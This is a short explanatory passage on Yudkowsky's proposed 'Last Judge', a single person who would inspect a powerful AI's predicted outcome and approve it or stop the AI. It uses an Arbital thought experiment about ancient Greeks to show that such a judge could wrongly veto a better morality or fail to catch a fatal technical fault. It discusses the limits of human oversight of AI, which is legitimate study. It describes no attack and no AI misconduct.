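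Someone could inspect a binding verdict before it took effect. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would see the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The Arbital text explains the difficulty by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built such a system. If they had looked at the result, they might have been horrified that it contained no glorious deaths in battle, and overruled a better morality than their own. But without looking, they might have missed a technical fault that killed everyone. A Last Judge would face the same choice, and would have only one person's moral intuitions to tell an improvement from a disaster.
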